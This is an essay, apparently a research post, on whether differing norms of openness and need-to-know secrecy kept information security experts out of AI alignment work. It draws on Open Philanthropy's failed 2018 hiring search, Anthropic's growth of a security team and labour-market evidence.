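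A training technique that makes models both safer and more capable is the hardest of the three, because researchers can't separate the useful instructions from the dangerous ones. Structured access to a model trained this way lets outsiders test whether it is safer, and confidential reviewers can confirm that the technique works, but neither helps outsiders make their own models safer. Sharing the technique through the Frontier Model Forum would make the leading companies' models both safer and more capable. A delay gives people some time to prepare, but everyone gets both effects once the technique is published.

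Announcing the technique without describing it could also make the secret last less time, as Gidney's reasons suggest. Suppose three rival groups each have an independent 10% chance per month of discovering the technique. The chance that at least one succeeds in a given month is 1 − 0.9^3, or 27%, so the secret lasts 3.7 months on average. If the announcement raises each group's chance to 25%, the combined monthly chance rises to 58% and the average falls to 1.7 months. The company loses more than half its lead, and nobody else's models become safer until a rival finds the technique.

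For a technique like this, the norm of open publication requires releasing the same document that the need-to-know rule requires restricting, so the two norms clash. Such conflicts are probably uncommon, since much of what alignment researchers produce is more like the behavioural finding or the evaluator's report. But they can involve the field's most valuable work, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

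## Did the difference in norms keep security experts out?

Open publication and need-to-know secrecy conflict over only a few alignment results, because researchers can usually publish part of a result and withhold the rest. But a security expert choosing a career would not have examined individual results to find this out. They might have looked at a forum full of half-finished ideas, assumed that nobody there could keep a secret, and taken a job at a bank. If enough experts did this, the difference in norms could have kept security expertise out of the field.

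### How much the communities prized openness

Researchers' behavior is the best support for the first premise, that the founding communities prized openness. Machine learning researchers often posted papers before peer review, and writers on LessWrong earned their standing by arguing in public.

But the machine learning researchers published openly largely out of habit and for their careers, and MIRI began keeping its research private by default in 2018. The people trying to hire security experts also wanted candidates who could keep their work confidential. Zabel and Muehlhauser advised in 2019 that candidates should have "discretion, and comfort doing confidential work for extended periods of time". The premise is therefore true of the culture a newcomer would have met online, but much less true of the employers.

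### What security staff ask of researchers

The second premise is that security work needed norms incompatible with this openness. This premise holds for a training technique that makes models both safer and more capable. OpenAI's dismissal of the safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni in October 2026 also shows that the two sides can disagree badly about what staff may tell outsiders.

Most protective work is more mundane. In a May 2025 report, Anthropic said that employees who need access to model weights must prove their identity with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and that the access is temporary. The company also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so a thief would need a long time to copy such large files. Its laptops can run only approved programs. These measures do not stop researchers from publishing papers, and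 Anthropic itself described them publicly.

Security measures do slow people down. Jarrah Bloomfield, who wrote 80,000 Hours' 2023 review of information security careers, warns that security staff regularly have to ask colleagues to change how they work, usually in ways that add hurdles. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), the company has built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, and most of the effort has gone into testing how much this would reduce productivity. Researchers may well resent such measures, but mainly because of the lost time. Security officers hear that complaint in every industry, so it gives them no special reason to avoid alignment.

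Anthropic also publishes this roadmap with some passages removed, partly so that attackers learn less about its defences, and gives the full version to every full-time employee. A strict believer in need-to-know would probably object to sharing the full version so widely, because few employees need the removed details for their work. Many security officers could still accept this compromise, and it suggests that the two norms conflict over only a small share of what an alignment group knows. For the second premise to matter, security experts must have cared a lot about that small share, or mistakenly thought the norms conflicted over everything the group knows.

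### Open Philanthropy's failed search

The third premise, that this incompatibility deterred security experts or made them unwelcome, is the one that would explain their absence. The best-documented attempt to hire one began in February 2018, when Open Philanthropy started a preliminary search for a full-time expert. This person would have worked out which protections were feasible and how well they would deter attackers, helped the groups it funded to install them, and built up a wider circle of experts concerned with global catastrophic risks. More than a year later, the search had failed. Zabel and Muehlhauser gave these reasons:

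- Senior security professionals and candidates for the job consistently told them that it was a "seller's market".
- Talented experts could choose among interesting jobs, often running large teams, with pay in the six to seven figures.
- Open Philanthropy's needs were unusual, so the job would bring less prestige and do less for a later career than one at a large technology company.
- The work was varied and did not match a recognised job title, which made it less attractive to cautious candidates.
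- Open Philanthropy knew little about the security profession, so it had trouble attracting candidates and judging them.
- It was particularly careful about hiring anyone who would see sensitive information and learn where systems were weak.
- As a funder, it might unintentionally put pressure on groups to work with its new expert even if they had misgivings.

Nobody in this account turned the job down because alignment researchers published too much. The two reasons that involve trust both concern the employer, Open Philanthropy, which hesitated to share its secrets with outsiders. That is almost the opposite of experts avoiding the field because it couldn't keep secrets.

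This is an employer's explanation of why people did not take its job. Candidates may have been too polite to mention that the field seemed careless, and Zabel and Muehlhauser could not question people who never considered applying. But the two had talked to senior professionals as well as candidates, and a complaint about openness would have been worth reporting, because changing a few habits is easier than matching a seven-figure salary. They don't say what Open Philanthropy offered, so it is hard to tell how much a higher salary would have helped.

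The role was also hard to fill. One reader commented that hiring security consultants had been no harder than hiring usually is, and guessed that $200 an hour or more would buy good advice on encrypting cloud servers. The reply was that Open Philanthropy had tried a few consultants without success. It wanted someone more like a security officer, who could think through unusual threats, including attacks by governments, and design partly custom protection against them. It had struggled to find experienced people who could readily adapt their standard methods to such threats.

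Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated that groups working on catastrophic risks, mostly in AI, could use about 3 to 15 security experts at the time. They thought it more likely than not that demand would exceed 25 within ten years, and at least plausible that it would exceed 75. With so few vacancies, a dozen hires might have ended the shortage. It could be explained by a few people turning down jobs, whether over pay or because the forums had put them off.

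Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people had the necessary skills. If 5% of them took catastrophic risks from AI seriously, 5% of those would accept the pay and prestige, and employers would trust a tenth of those people, there would be 2.5 suitable candidates. If the field's openness then put off one in five, 2 would remain. Doubling the number of people willing to accept the pay would raise the total from 2.5 to 5, so pay would matter much more. But if openness put off nine in ten, only 0.25 candidates would remain, and norms would be a serious obstacle. The search would probably fail either way, so we can't tell from its failure how many people openness put off.

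### What security professionals thought of the field

A limited search found no survey or testimony in which security professionals said they had stayed away from alignment research because it was too open or too secretive. The third premise therefore lacks direct evidence, but this is only a weak reason to doubt it, since people rarely explain in public why they didn't enter a field.

The closest thing to an example is a reader of Zabel and Muehlhauser who refused to fill in the form for people interested in security jobs because it was hosted by Google and required a Google account. The reader pointed out that Google makes its money from personal data, predicted that many good security-minded people would stop at that point, and copied out the questions for anyone else who refused to log in. This security-conscious reader was objecting to the community's carelessness with applicants' privacy,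 not to preprints or public argument.

Other comments suggest that security professionals disagreed with the field about the danger. One reader, who had done a little security work and once tried to hire a security officer, wrote that many acquaintances in the profession thought effective altruists were wrong about global catastrophic risks, though many of them did worry that surveillance could help a totalitarian state entrench itself. Another reader asked what their objections were, but no one in the thread answered. The first reader had also noticed differences in personality and mindset that were hard to put into words. The same reader suggested trying to interest established security experts in catastrophic risk, as well as training people who already worried about it.

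Security professionals could also doubt that AI mattered to their work. In *How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care*, a writer who runs a course on AI security and has worked in the area since 2020 recalls that most of them were then sceptical that AI would change their field much. Effective altruists did not yet count AI security as part of AI safety. If that was typical, neither group was seeking out the other.

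Surveys of other professions help only a little. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Security experts might have been unworried for the same reason, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about the subject. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* covers 111 national security experts. A majority saw the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe as at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership, according to the institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). The respondents included former senior officials and retired generals or admirals, who are not the people an alignment group would hire to protect its servers. Their views in 2026 are also weak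 evidence of what security experts thought in 2018, but they suggest that people used to handling secrets can take the risk seriously.

Two stories in the comments on Bloomfield's review describe a more specific clash. In one, a company with altruistic goals hired contractors to protect it from a break-in that could stop it achieving those goals. Although the company had explained its aims clearly, the contractors wrote policies suited to reassuring customers and told staff not to be the reason the company "loses a sale". The commenter didn't blame the contractors much, because lots of companies pretend to care more about their mission than about money.

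In the other story, the commenter asked the security chief of a large technology company what harm could result if someone stole powerful technology from an AI start-up. The chief recommended insurance against cyberattacks. The commenter objected that insurance would not stop a foreign state from using a language model to brainwash its citizens. The chief first replied that nobody could sue the start-up for that anyway, but then agreed with the objection.

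These are one person's anecdotes, but they suggest a cultural barrier that is more plausible than openness. Commercial security staff mostly protect a company from losses, and many explicitly do not try to defend it against governments. Alignment groups wanted protection against governments, largely for the benefit of people outside the organisation. Someone trained in commercial security could find that goal strange even if alignment researchers kept every paper secret.

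The third premise could also be true of experts who joined but found themselves unwelcome. Bloomfield writes that security professionals quite often realise they are making little difference, because their employer only wants to satisfy regulators and customers. That happens across the profession, and readers who commented on Zabel and Muehlhauser's post showed the opposite attitude by welcoming the subject. One who worked at Google had applied for a six-month internal posting as a security engineer because of it.

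### How Anthropic built a security team

Anthropic was able to hire security experts, and the timing helps show what had been missing. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), Ladish recalls that Anthropic's security team in 2022 consisted of Ladish and Ben Mann, both part-time. By February 2024 Anthropic had a few dozen security staff and planned to double that number soon.

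The whole company was growing quickly too. Pasricha, in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* (2023), reports that Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of 2023 and 300 by December. Two half-time employees were therefore about 1% of the workforce at the start of the year, whereas 30 security staff would be 10% in December. The second figure is rough, since "a few dozen" could mean 24 or 48, but the security team clearly grew much faster than the rest of the company.

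Anthropic also hired the kind of person Open Philanthropy had wanted. Jason Clinton joined in April 2023 as its first chief information security officer after more than a decade at Google, according to his Databricks speaker biography. His last job at Google involved defending the systems behind the Chrome browser against advanced persistent threats, skilled attackers who try to stay inside a network unnoticed and often work for governments. Anthropic later made Vitaly Gudanets, formerly head of security at Netflix, its chief information security officer and kept Clinton as deputy. The Stack, a technology publication, reported at the time that Anthropic was hiring for many security roles.

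Anthropic did not have to give up publishing safety research to attract security experts. One of its researchers said in late 2023 that its policy was still to publish such work even when this hurt it commercially. Some candidates may have disliked that policy and gone elsewhere, but enough accepted it for Anthropic to build a substantial team within two years.

In May 2025, Anthropic reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in security and closely related roles, the latest staffing figure published. Its October 2026 roadmap puts security first among four areas for improvement but gives no staffing figure. The 2025 share is lower than the rough 10% for the end of 2023. The rest of the company may have grown faster than the security staff, or the two figures may count different jobs.

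Anthropic had a written reason for the size of the team. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions its models require, Anthropic expects roughly 5–10% of employees to work on security under the ASL-3 standard. That standard applies to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, so the policy links staffing to how dangerous a stolen model would be. Anthropic hired Clinton two years before that version, so the policy can't explain the hire. But by the end of 2023 investors had put more than $7 billion into the company, and it had a lot to lose.

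Zabel and Muehlhauser's forecast turned out to be cautious. If Anthropic's security staff count as working on catastrophic risk, that company alone probably had more than 25 such people within five years. Most of them presumably came for a well-paid job at a fast-growing company, which Open Philanthropy could not offer in 2018.

### The rival explanations compared

Five other explanations compete with the clash of norms. If each were the main cause, different things should have happened.

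| Explanation | What should have happened | What did happen |
|---|---|---|
| Clashing norms | Experts object to openness, and hiring rises when norms change | No such objections found. Hiring rose as companies became more secretive, but their models were also becoming more valuable |
| The labour market | Ordinary employers struggle to hire too, and rich ones do better | Both |
| Little worth stealing | Hiring rises with the value of the models | It did at Anthropic, but Open Philanthropy had started looking earlier |
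| Security was someone else's job | Research agendas and career advice leave it out | They mostly did until the early 2020s |
| Disagreement about the risk | Experts doubt the danger and therefore stay away | Some doubted it, but it is unclear how many stayed away as a result |
| Weak commercial incentives | Companies defend themselves against criminals but not the most capable governments | Anthropic's 2025 standard did this |

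The labour market best explains why Open Philanthropy failed. The shortage extended beyond alignment. The Information reported in 2025 that security executives everywhere had long complained that experienced staff were hard to find. It described the jobs as high-pressure and likely to cause burnout, and said some executives had begun to use AI instead of hiring. 80,000 Hours cited an official projection that the number of information security analysts in the United States would grow by 35% between 2021 and 2031. AI companies told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that they also struggled to fill these roles. An alignment nonprofit had to compete for staff with technology companies that could offer more money and a clearer career.

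But a tight labour market can't explain why so few alignment groups were looking for security experts. Part of the reason is that they had little to steal. In 2012 a research group could reasonably spend its money on another mathematician instead. As models became expensive to train, a group would lose more money from a theft, and Anthropic's hiring fits this well. Open Philanthropy is a partial exception because it looked for an expert in 2018, before model weights were worth very much. It expected more serious attacks in future, and it also worried about biological information that was already dangerous.

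Alignment researchers could also think of security as someone else's job. Google published the design of the transformer, some of its most valuable research, in 2017. It also employed some of the best security experts, and in 2019 Zabel and Muehlhauser suggested its security teams as a place to train. Google's researchers could leave security to those teams. A nonprofit with ten employees had no security team, so if its researchers took the same attitude, nobody handled security.

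Google's example also counts against the third premise, because if open publication repelled security experts in general, it should have repelled them there. A defender could reply that Google's security engineers rarely dealt with its AI researchers and so never experienced the clash, whereas a security officer at a small alignment group would have faced it every day. That is possible, but then the small group's lack of separate departments would be at least as much a cause as the norms.

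Disagreement about the risk probably hurt recruitment most at the employers that paid least. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is a fantasy might still secure an AI company's network for a large salary and interesting problems, but would have little reason to accept less money and prestige from a group that exists to prevent such a catastrophe. A funder could therefore partly offset the disagreement by paying more. Zabel and Muehlhauser expected people already worried about catastrophic risks to find the drawbacks of these jobs easier to accept, which is why they hoped such people would retrain.

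Commercial incentives explain why protection was still inadequate after companies had begun to hire security experts. RAND sorts defences into five levels. The third should stop well-resourced criminals, and the fifth should stop the most capable governments even when they are determined to get in. Ladish guessed in early 2024 that most AI companies were between the second and third levels. RAND estimated that reaching the fifth might take five years of research, and Ladish estimated that it might take about a third of a company's budget. A company that spent this much would fall behind rivals that didn't.

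The standard that Anthropic adopted in May 2025 fits this account. Anthropic aimed to stop criminal gangs, corporate spies and broad, untargeted attacks by governments. The standard did not cover governments that targeted the company specifically, or employees who already had access to the systems holding the weights. Anthropic has since become more ambitious, but in May 2026 it postponed work on isolated networks to concentrate on a long list of ordinary improvements, according to its roadmap. By October it was planning to run some models in isolated environments soon. These decisions depended on cost, speed and feasibility, and openness doesn't seem to have been a factor.

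The timing of the hiring doesn't by itself show whether security experts came because norms changed or because the research became more valuable. Companies began to publish less around 2022 because their research had become commercially valuable, and that value also gave them a reason and the money to hire security experts. A defender of the third premise could say that the experts came because the companies had finally become secretive. Testing that would require an organisation where only the norms or only the value of the research changed.

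MIRI comes fairly close to a test of this, because it became secretive in 2018 without having valuable models to protect. If openness had been the main obstacle, secrecy should have made MIRI more attractive to security experts. MIRI's leaders expected secrecy to make recruiting harder, and in 2019 Zabel and Muehlhauser, who thanked MIRI staff for their feedback, still expected the shortage of security experts to continue. But they did not report how many security experts MIRI had, and one small institute would be weak evidence in any case.

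A better test would compare secretive groups, such as MIRI and Conjecture, with nonprofits of similar size and pay that published nearly everything, to see how many security experts each attracted. This prediction can't be tested without those figures. The number of applicants for each vacancy would be more informative than the number of people employed, because a secretive group needs more security staff than an open one and would presumably try harder to hire them.

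On this evidence, the search failed because of pay, prestige and an unusual job description, and few groups were searching because what the field had to protect was of little value. A clash of norms could have put off a few more people. Even a few would have mattered, since the field needed perhaps a dozen, but there is no sign yet that anyone was put off for this reason.

### Whether anyone decided to exclude them

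The fourth premise, that nobody decided to keep security experts out, has much better support. Yudkowsky wanted them in 2017, Open Philanthropy was searching for one in 2018, and the Effective Altruism Forum gave Zabel and Muehlhauser's post a prize. No group is known to have had a rule against hiring them.

Some smaller decisions did have some of the same effect. Open Philanthropy was deliberately cautious about access, which made a difficult search harder. Some people in the community had also advised against careers in information security. When a reader asked why, the reply in the comments on Zabel and Muehlhauser was that the main concern had been how many important jobs there would be in the next couple of decades. That was a reasonable concern when the whole field needed 3 to 15 people. But if potential recruits hear that there are few jobs, fewer train, and an employer who later creates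 a job finds nobody to fill it.

Leaving something out by default is arguably a choice when someone knows about the gap, could afford to fill it and spends the money on something else. Calling it a choice seems too strong for people who never thought about the gap, such as a philosopher writing about superintelligence in 2005 who never considered hiring a security officer.

By that standard, the answer changes over time. Before about 2017, few people in the field had much reason to consider the question. After 2019, its main funder had publicly described the shortage, and anyone planning a research group or training programme could have taken it into account. 80,000 Hours still took until 2023 to make information security a priority path. Some of that delay was sensible, because organisations have to investigate a career before recommending it, but four years is long for a field that changes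 as quickly as AI.

The premise is about intention, and it remains true if every group merely had something more urgent to do. But a funder can still be responsible for a predictable result it did not want, just as a landlord who keeps postponing a repair is responsible for the leak. Assigning blame therefore requires knowing who was aware of the shortage and what they could have done, and the absence of a decision doesn't settle either question.

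AI companies have since made more explicit choices about security. When Anthropic specified which attackers its 2025 standard would not cover, it was deciding how much to spend on security, and therefore roughly how many experts to employ. Nobody was trying to exclude security experts, but by then their number depended on an approved budget.
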